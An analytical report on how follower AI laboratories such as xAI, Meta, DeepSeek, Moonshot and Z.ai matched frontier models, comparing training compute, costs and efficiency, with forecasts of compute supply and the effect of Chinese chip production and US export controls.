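OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traces how other organizations came to have similar models. Seven months after GPT-3's publication, DeepMind, then Google's sister company, had a better model, Gopher, trained with about 1.8 times as much compute. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeeded with OPT-175B after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried but had not succeeded by the time of the study.

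Cottier found that access to compute was the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of experienced staff. Data was a minor obstacle, since collecting GPT-3's raw text cost only about a thirtieth as much as the compute for a typical project. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, but they had lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful.

Waiting made it cheaper for Meta to replicate GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. The difference is partly due to Meta's newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient. With experiments and failed attempts included, the estimates are $49 million and $6 million.

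A bigger budget could also make up for some lack of skill. Cottier estimated that replicating GPT-3 with about $2 million of compute would have required talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, a team could have afforded more failures, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Google announced a comparable model, Gemini Ultra, nine months later, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus after twelve months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took sixteen months and DeepSeek V3 took twenty-one. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used 5e25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8e25, both roughly twice GPT-4's compute. DeepSeek V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI inferred the figure for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6e25 FLOP, from benchmark scores, so it is weak evidence of how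 much compute a follower needed.

### xAI: reaching GPT-5's level with far more compute

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Less than two years later, it had carried out the largest known training run. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 1e26 FLOP in the dataset used for Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6e26 FLOP, 15 times that for Grok 2 and 22 times that for GPT-4.

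Grok 4 followed in July 2025, reaching GPT-5's level a month before OpenAI released GPT-5. But it took about five times as much compute as GPT-5 in Epoch AI's comparison, and closer to ten times if GPT-5 took only 5e25 FLOP. This is the clearest case here of a follower reaching the frontier by using more compute.

xAI then fell behind. In November 2025, Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, and the company planned to release it in early 2026. It had still not appeared in December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. In April, Musk had said that the company's Colossus II data centre was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion.

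Meanwhile, the company worked on smaller models. According to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters, half as many as Grok 4, and was trained partly on data from the coding tool Cursor. OpenAI had made a similar move from the huge GPT-4.5 to the smaller GPT-5. Grok 4.6 came out in August 2026, by which time Grok's developer was called SpaceXAI (SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026)). In November, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8, then in testing, was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

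A shortage of chips probably wasn't the main reason for the delay. According to a SpaceX filing cited by 凤凰网, Colossus II also supplies Anthropic with about 325,000 GPUs, more than three times as many as OpenAI says it used to train Astra. Musk has said the team spent six to eight months rewriting its training and inference software from scratch, with help from engineers who had written software for SpaceX's rockets.

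### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta had enough compute for a GPT-5-sized run before GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of the training compute for Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training in mid-2025, was 5.2e25 FLOP, almost the same as the rough estimate for GPT-5. But Meta was reportedly discussing whether to abandon Behemoth in favour of a closed model. It then hired heavily for a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

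By October 2026, Meta had a new model, Muse Wonder, which ranked below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). More than a year of heavy spending on researchers and compute had not put Meta ahead of a much smaller Chinese company on that index. We don't know how much compute went into Muse Wonder, so we can't tell whether Meta trained too small a model or used its compute badly.

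Google's problem in 2023, by contrast, was that it had been slow to commit. DeepMind had a model that beat GPT-3 in 2020 but, by Cottier's estimate, delayed publishing the results by nine months. When Google committed to competing with GPT-4, it had the chips and staff to do so within a year. Its Gemini 3 Pro later passed GPT-5 less than four months after GPT-5's release.

Google's position has risen and fallen with its releases. In July 2026, scaling01 found that Google had fallen behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index. By late October, its new Gemini 4 Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra on that index and near the top of the ECI. A company with Google's resources can fall behind and recover more than once, so any single comparison is a poor guide to its long-run position.

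Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021, so it started with much of the knowledge that other followers had to acquire. Epoch AI estimates that its training runs grew from 1.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 1.5e26 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, though it labels the second figure speculative. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released between the two, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that its training didn't involve a larger or more expensive model.

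By October 2026, Anthropic shared first place on the ECI with OpenAI. In July, scaling01 had found that Anthropic was gaining 18.1 ECI points a year, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI, even when Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate, was excluded. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent more on compute than Anthropic in 2025, so Anthropic didn't catch up by spending more.

### Why similar compute gave different results

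Timing is part of the answer. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 both came out in February 2025, and both used several times as much compute as GPT-5. New reinforcement learning methods then made it possible to match them with a much smaller pre-training run. Epoch AI notes that laboratories were all scrambling to work out reasoning at about this time, and that reasoning improved efficiency far more than most innovations. Any company that had just paid for a very large pre-training run, including OpenAI, got less for its money.

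Experience also matters. Cottier found that a large budget lets a less skilled team replicate GPT-3. xAI's first two years fit this finding well, since the company reached the frontier with a less efficient training recipe and many chips. But this works only while the follower can afford a training run several times the size of the leader's. Once OpenAI trained Astra with roughly 7e26 FLOP, xAI would have needed several times that much compute to repeat what it did with Grok 4.

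The companies also used their chips differently. xAI divided Colossus II among seven training runs and an outside customer. Anthropic's staff included people who had already trained a frontier model, whereas xAI spent months of 2026 rebuilding basic software. Any of these differences could explain the results, and a comparison of four companies can't show which ones do.

### DeepSeek: from R1 to V4

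DeepSeek had much less compute, but four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, DeepSeek's R1 matched it on many reasoning tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training used about 4e24 FLOP, compared with 4e25 for o1. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training, so the tenfold difference is approximate.

DeepSeek's R1 shows that a follower could match a new kind of model, OpenAI's o1, within months and on a much smaller training budget. It doesn't show how much of the saving came from DeepSeek's own methods, because DeepSeek's training data included text from OpenAI's models and OpenAI wasn't trying to train o1 as cheaply as possible.

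DeepSeek released its next major model in spring 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its pre-training took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7e24 FLOP, about three times V3's compute and a fifth of GPT-5's estimated total. CAISI rated V4-Pro level with GPT-5.

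DeepSeek changed the data as well as the model. It filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk from templates, and collected more long documents, especially scientific papers. Late in pre-training, it added examples of agents at work. For post-training, it first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. A single model then wrote its own answers and learned to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. This is strict distillation, but the teachers were DeepSeek's own models.

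Training at this scale also caused problems that more chips alone wouldn't have solved. V4's loss kept spiking, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. The team found two changes that kept training stable, but it doesn't fully understand why they work. DeepSeek has published both, so other followers can use them without repeating the failures.

V4 comes in two sizes that share almost the same recipe and data, so comparing them gives an unusually clean view of the effect of compute. The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took 2.5e24 FLOP, about a quarter of V4-Pro's compute. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Flash reaches reasoning scores similar to V4-Pro's if it can think for longer, and it matches V4-Pro on several agent benchmarks. It does worse on factual knowledge and on the hardest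 agent tasks.

V4-Flash also shows how quickly efficiency improved. Its pre-training used about three quarters as much compute as V3's, yet before post-training it beat V3.2, V3's updated successor, on most of DeepSeek's tests.

### Moonshot: adding scale

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a similar amount of compute to DeepSeek V3. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them used per token, and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3e24 FLOP. Moonshot kept that design and continued to improve the model with further training. In April 2026, the resulting Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on the ECI.

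Moonshot then decided that post-training wasn't enough. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, summarizes the company's argument that developers of open models had improved post-training quickly but had mostly left pre-trained models at around a trillion parameters. If that continued, Moonshot argued, open models would become more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3 therefore has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, more than three times as many as K2 uses.

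If Moonshot trained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did V4-Pro, pre-training would have taken about 2.1e25 FLOP, seven times K2's compute and 3% of Astra's estimated total. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that better design, training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. On these numbers, effective compute rose about 17-fold in a year, and more of the increase came from added compute than from efficiency.

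The extra scale seems to have helped most on long tasks. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 42% on SWE Marathon, a test of extended programming work, compared with 13% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On GPQA's science questions, it reports scores of 93.5% for K3 and 91.2% for GLM-5.2. The models differ in more than size, but DeepSeek's two V4 models show a similar pattern.

Reinforcement learning at this level was also a large undertaking. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated computing environments while training and evaluating K3. It trained nine teacher models, covering three areas at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model. An early version of K3 did most of the team's optimization of low-level GPU code.

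It isn't clear which chips Moonshot used for all this. Tom's Hardware (2026), a technology news site, infers from the company's disclosures that Moonshot had export-grade Nvidia chips and others from an unnamed manufacturer. But some of those disclosures describe the hardware Moonshot used to test K3's ability to write GPU code, and it may have trained the model on different hardware.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, using the same pre-trained model as K3 with more post-training. *JFinBench* (2026) found that it scored 3.5 points higher than K3 on Japanese financial exams at the same size. K3.1 Pro also passed Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. If K3's pre-training took only 3% of Astra's compute, that index result is better evidence that post-training can target what the index measures than that a model with Astra's general ability requires so little compute.

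Moonshot could not offer the larger model, K3, at the low prices that had made earlier Chinese models popular. Fortune (2026) gives K3's price as $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Moonshot also had to pause new subscriptions soon after launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

### Z.ai: borrowing methods

Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, used 1.2e25 FLOP for its GLM-4 model in January 2024. Two years later, Z.ai trained GLM-5, a far better model, with about half as much compute. *GLM-5* (2026) reports 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion in use per token, and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to 6.8e24 FLOP. Its successor, GLM-5.1, almost matched GPT-5 in April 2026.

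Some of the improvement came from other laboratories. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which compares each token with only the most relevant earlier tokens. This cut the computation needed for attention on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. DeepSeek had used 944 billion tokens to adapt its own model to the method, but Z.ai needed only 20 billion and found little or no loss of quality. To choose web pages, Z.ai extended the type of filter that Li and colleagues had published with DataComp-LM, and added a second filter to find useful facts in text the first had rated poorly.

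*GLM-5* also describes adapting the model to seven families of Chinese chips. The adaptation lets GLM-5 run without Nvidia hardware, which helps a company under export controls serve its customers. It is not evidence that Z.ai could have trained the model on those chips.

GLM-5.1 and V4-Pro provide a rough check on how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5 after eight months, using about a seventh of the compute if it kept GLM-5's pre-training. By CAISI's rating, V4-Pro matched GPT-5 after about the same time with a fifth of the compute. These results imply yearly reductions of about 20-fold and 12-fold, close to the 10- to 20-fold range that seemed most plausible from the statistical studies. But if GPT-5's true compute was half or twice the estimate, the yearly reduction could be anywhere from 4-fold to 56-fold.

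### What the final run leaves out

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, the best-known number in this debate. Osmonbekov reports that US agencies accused DeepSeek of using distillation to understate the cost. The figure is believable as the cost of one training run. At $2 per GPU-hour, it pays for 2.8 million GPU-hours. To do V3's 3.3e24 FLOP of training in that time, each chip must perform 3.3e14 operations a second. That is a third of the 16-bit peak speed of the chip DeepSeek used, the H800, which is the export version of Nvidia's H100.

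But most of the cost of developing a model, at OpenAI and at other companies, comes from work other than the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
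|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If the final run's share of DeepSeek's research compute spending was in the same range, a $5.6 million run would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million. That is still very little by OpenAI's standards, but a company that budgeted only for the final run would exhaust its money long before it had a model like V3.

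Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn what works from the leaders and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. The data covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it doesn't show how much experimentation a follower can avoid. The shares also measure money rather than FLOP, and experiments usually use chips less fully than final runs do.

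### The cases compared

In the table, the time taken runs from the release of the model that the follower matched.

| Follower and model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Level reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | at least 4.6e26 | GPT-5 | One month before its release |
| Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2e25 (preliminary) | Meta reportedly considered abandoning it | – |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | not public | GPT-5 (ECI) | 3.4 months |
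| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | not public | GPT-6 Astra (ECI) | Under 2 months |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 4e24 | o1-preview (several tests) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | 9.7e24 | GPT-5 (CAISI) | 8 months |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | about 6.8e24 | GPT-5 (ECI) | 8 months |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | at least 3e24 | GPT-5 (ECI) | 8 months |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | about 2e25, if trained on 33 trillion tokens | GPT-5.3-Codex (ECI) | 5 months |

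A follower evidently doesn't need as much compute as the leader to match a fixed level later. Three Chinese laboratories reached GPT-5's level about eight months after its release, using at most a fifth of its estimated compute. Google reached it in less than half that time and xAI slightly before GPT-5's release, but both had far larger budgets.

None of the compute-poor laboratories in the table has led the ECI. Moonshot has come as close as any of them, and it did so after greatly increasing the size of its model. This suggests that leading requires large compute, or at least that no one has yet found a substitute, but Meta's and xAI's records show that large compute isn't enough.

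Good models may also lead to more compute, since they attract customers and investors whose money buys it. Anthropic's budget grew as its models succeeded, so some of the link between compute and results comes from good results funding more compute. Moonshot may be starting on the same path. It raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to Fortune.

### The followers that are easy to forget

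All these companies are well known because at least one of their models did well. scaling01 similarly says its trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai may look steep partly because these are the Chinese labs whose risky bets succeeded. A lab that made the same bets and failed would rarely appear in such a comparison.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models gives a less selective sample. It contains 33 models from twelve developers, and each model was trained with at least 1e25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's compute. The developers include the oil company Saudi Aramco, the Chinese technology company Huawei, the French company Mistral and the American start-up Inflection. By October 2026, only three of the twelve were at the top of the ECI: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

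Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, used 2.1e25 FLOP, the same as GPT-4 and more than twice the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Two years later, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored Mistral Large 4, which has about twice as many parameters, on *JFinBench*'s financial exams. Inflection trained two models with around 1e25 FLOP each before Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

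Even this sample leaves out some failures. Epoch AI looked for large models from lesser-known laboratories by searching leaderboards for scores at least as good as those of the weaker models known to be above 1e25 FLOP. This search would probably have missed a company that used that much compute and got a poor model, so the true success rate among followers with large compute is probably lower than in the list.

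The bias is probably worse for compute-poor followers, because there are more of them and a weak small model attracts even less attention. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai show what a laboratory with good methods can do on a limited budget, but not how likely a new laboratory with the same budget would be to repeat their results.

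## Forecasts of the compute each side will have

Followers have matched GPT-5 with less compute than OpenAI used, but no compute-poor developer has led the ECI. Followers' chances of matching the next models depend partly on how many chips each side gets. Several groups have forecast this, some as far ahead as 2030.

### How forecasters count compute

The simplest way to forecast training compute is to assume it keeps growing at its past rate. If the largest run uses C₀ FLOP today and compute grows by a factor g each year, the largest run in t years will use C₀ × g^t. The result is very sensitive to g. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's estimated 7e26 FLOP in September 2026, growth of 3, 4 or 5 times a year gives about 8e28, 3e29 or 7e29 FLOP at the end of 2030.

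Another method is to count chips. Researchers estimate chip sales from financial reports and convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

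*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the AI computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the size and number of cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the chips inside can draw. Cottier and Bye left out one group of buildings with too little cooling for AI, and looked for moving fans and water vapour to see which of the others were running. To work out which chips were inside, they used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips start running four months after they are sold. They estimate that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the opening of another building to late December 2026, based on a completion filing announced by a local government.

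Some companies also disclose their power use or spending. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts this capacity into a number of chips by assuming that what OpenAI added each year held the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. This gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for 2025, up from 390,000 a year earlier.

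OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 supports that figure. A fleet that grew steadily between those two sizes would have averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and $16 billion is enough to rent that many for the year at the usual market price of roughly $2 an hour each.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. The study estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow:

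| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several regions (2 to 45 GW) | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips (20 to 400 million H100-equivalents) | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays within the hardware | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that 2e29 was probably feasible, and that power would be the first limit to bind, followed by chips.

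The power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A 2e29 FLOP run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

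Delays within the hardware limit how much useful training a run of fixed length can do, however many chips it has. A model's layers have to run in order, and adding chips doesn't remove the wait between steps. Developers can get more out of each step by processing more tokens at once, but beyond a certain number the extra tokens add little to what the model learns.

If the estimate for Astra is right, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about as fast as forecast by late 2026. Fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 gives about 7e26 FLOP in September 2026, the same as Astra's central estimate. But xAI had already used 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3 by February 2025, and the record grew by only about half in the next 19 months.

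The supply of power and chips has grown faster than the study's central projection. Epoch AI assumed that power for American AI data centres would grow 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, which gives 9.5 GW at the end of 2026. Outside forecasters now expect OpenAI and Anthropic alone to have 5 to 6 GW each by then. Nvidia will ship an estimated 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole industry had sold in all previous years. The study correctly identified chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in chip production, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists the same two for 2025.

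One data centre can already support a training run within the study's range for 2030. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee, the largest in the world, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. At 35% utilization, it could do about 4e27 FLOP in 90 days, nearly six times Astra's estimated total. In nine months, the longest run the study considered, it could do 2.4e28 FLOP with 8-bit arithmetic.

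The 2024 study mostly left aside whether companies would pay for such runs. Epoch AI returned to the question in May 2026 and concluded that fourfold annual growth can't last. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have around 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would then have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

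A slowdown would lower the forecast, but not by orders of magnitude. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year until the end of 2028 and then doubles each year, it reaches about 7e28 FLOP at the end of 2030, a third of the 2024 projection. Followers that still had room to expand could then narrow the compute gap.

### Early expectations for GPT-6

Under the old pattern of 100 times more compute per generation, GPT-6 would use 2e29 FLOP. If compute grows fourfold a year, each generation takes 3.3 years, so GPT-5 would have come out in mid-2026 and GPT-6 in late 2029. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 about a year earlier than the pattern implied, and one called GPT-6 three years earlier. But Astra used roughly a 300th of the compute the pattern implied.

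Predictions of cost were wrong in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. The actual cost isn't public, but running 100,000 of these chips for 90 days takes 216 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 540 million H100-hours at 2.5 H100s per chip. At $2 per H100-hour, the run would have cost about $1.1 billion, or $2.2 billion if it took 180 days. Even buying the chips, at around $40,000 each, would cost only about $4 billion.

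The prediction looks more accurate as an estimate of OpenAI's total spending on research compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research and training, as in 2025, OpenAI will spend $25 billion on them.

### What the leaders have now

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest developers were using for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025.

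| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Google and Meta own far more chips than this, but Google rents many to cloud customers and Meta uses many to choose the posts and adverts people see. The order in the table is a poor guide to who has the best model. Anthropic probably had less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, yet it shared first place on the ECI with OpenAI in October 2026. Meta may have had almost as much compute as Anthropic but scored well below it.

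Anthropic is now catching up with OpenAI in compute too. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. If both rates continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in about a year.

Demand for chips still exceeds supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' AI investment at nearly $700 billion for 2026 and concluded that even this would not buy enough compute. Hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% by May. A follower that rents its chips pays that increase immediately, unless it had already signed a long contract.

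### Why the final run is a poor measure of what a follower needs

Astra's training run probably used less than a seventh of OpenAI's computing capacity. Its 100,000 processors are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, which is a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and the company has added a lot of capacity since.

Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion research compute budget in 2024. The company spent another $1.8 billion on running its models for users, according to Epoch AI, so final runs were only about 7% of its total compute spending. These numbers are approximate because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the end of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess over how many years the company had spread its research costs. Anthropic's split in 2025 was similar, with $4.1 billion going to research and training and $2.7 billion to serving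 users, according to Epoch AI.

Laboratories use most of their research compute for experiments. A laboratory with ten times the compute can test ten times as many ideas at a given size, or test the same number in runs ten times as large, which give more reliable results. A follower can copy published methods, but it has to do its own experiments to find an improvement that the leader lacks.

Serving users takes the rest, and the revenue pays for the next model. A follower that uses all its compute on one large training run may match the leader's scores but be unable to sell the model. Moonshot ran into this problem when it had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi K3. Newer hardware makes serving easier. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Companies that can't buy the newest chips miss much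 of that gain.

### Chinese chips

Cottier and Bye found that Huawei's Horinger site, probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2, which lowers Horinger's capacity to about 5.5% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, a tenth of what Colossus 2 has today.

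Even so, Horinger has enough compute for a run the size of GPT-5's. At 35% utilization, its chips could do 5e25 FLOP in about three weeks and match Astra's estimated total in about nine and a half months. The real times would probably be longer, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and the site has many other users. China's compute shortage is therefore less of an obstacle to reproducing GPT-5 than to running the experiments behind a better model and serving it to hundreds of millions of people.

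Chinese production of AI chips is far below American levels. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's. For 2025, Epoch estimated that Huawei made 800,000 chips, close to SemiAnalysis's independent count of 805,000.

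The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. Huawei has relied partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11%.

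As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of the chips themselves will matter more. American rules keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's can. Huawei plans to compensate by using larger packages that hold more silicon, and eventually by stacking layers of circuits. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip with stacked circuits in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

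An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the speed gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had shrunk from an order of magnitude in 2018 to a factor of three. The newer study projects that the gap will grow to a factor of about 17.5 in 2027. The older trend was based on chips that Huawei had already designed, some of them with parts from Taiwan and South Korea that Huawei can't now count on getting.

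Chinese buyers want more AI chips than Huawei can make, and the company has put off foreign sales, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at a site in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, 2026). That is about half of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make of that version in 2026, but only around 80,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek plans to serve users with the chips and has no current plans to train models on them. The site will be partly running in late 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

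### Export controls and rented chips

Because Chinese factories can't meet demand, American policy strongly affects how much compute Chinese followers get. The United States loosened one part of its controls in January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials used to presume they would refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, but now consider some applications case by case. These include applications for Nvidia's H200, a chip with more memory than the H100 and similar speed. The rule limits shipments of each product to China to half the volume sold to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

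The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, in which three million H200s have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

Chinese companies could also use chips abroad. In May, the US Department of Commerce confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, 2026). But a Chinese laboratory could still legally rent Nvidia chips from a foreign owner. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials began mapping these rentals after Kimi K3 drew attention to the gap.

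A rule issued in November closed the gap. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, says the rule also requires licences for sales to five more countries where chips are likely to be diverted, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the effect on Chinese developers as sudden and severe, because American companies were restricting distillation at the same time.

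Smuggling also adds to China's compute. A 2026 commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, estimates that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If these were all recent chips at $40,000 each, they would equal about 625,000 H100s, or 70% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Better enforcement of export controls could therefore affect Chinese laboratories as much as several years of growth at Huawei's factories.

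### Will the gap widen or narrow?

Rhodium Group compares all the compute installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have under two American policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chip production.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | 2030, fast growth |
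|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group thinks a policy between the two is most likely. Epoch AI's memory forecast suggests that slow growth in Chinese production is more plausible than fast growth, at least until 2028. If growth is slow, American policy makes more difference than anything Huawei does.

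Those who expect China to narrow the gap despite strict controls stress its electricity supply and the incentive to become self-sufficient. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's expansion of power generation could help it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would speed up Chinese chipmaking and end China's dependence on American technology.

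Chinese chips need more electricity for the same compute, but China can supply it more easily than most countries. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice the figure for OpenAI's data centres. However, China's main shortage is of chips, and extra electricity can't replace them.

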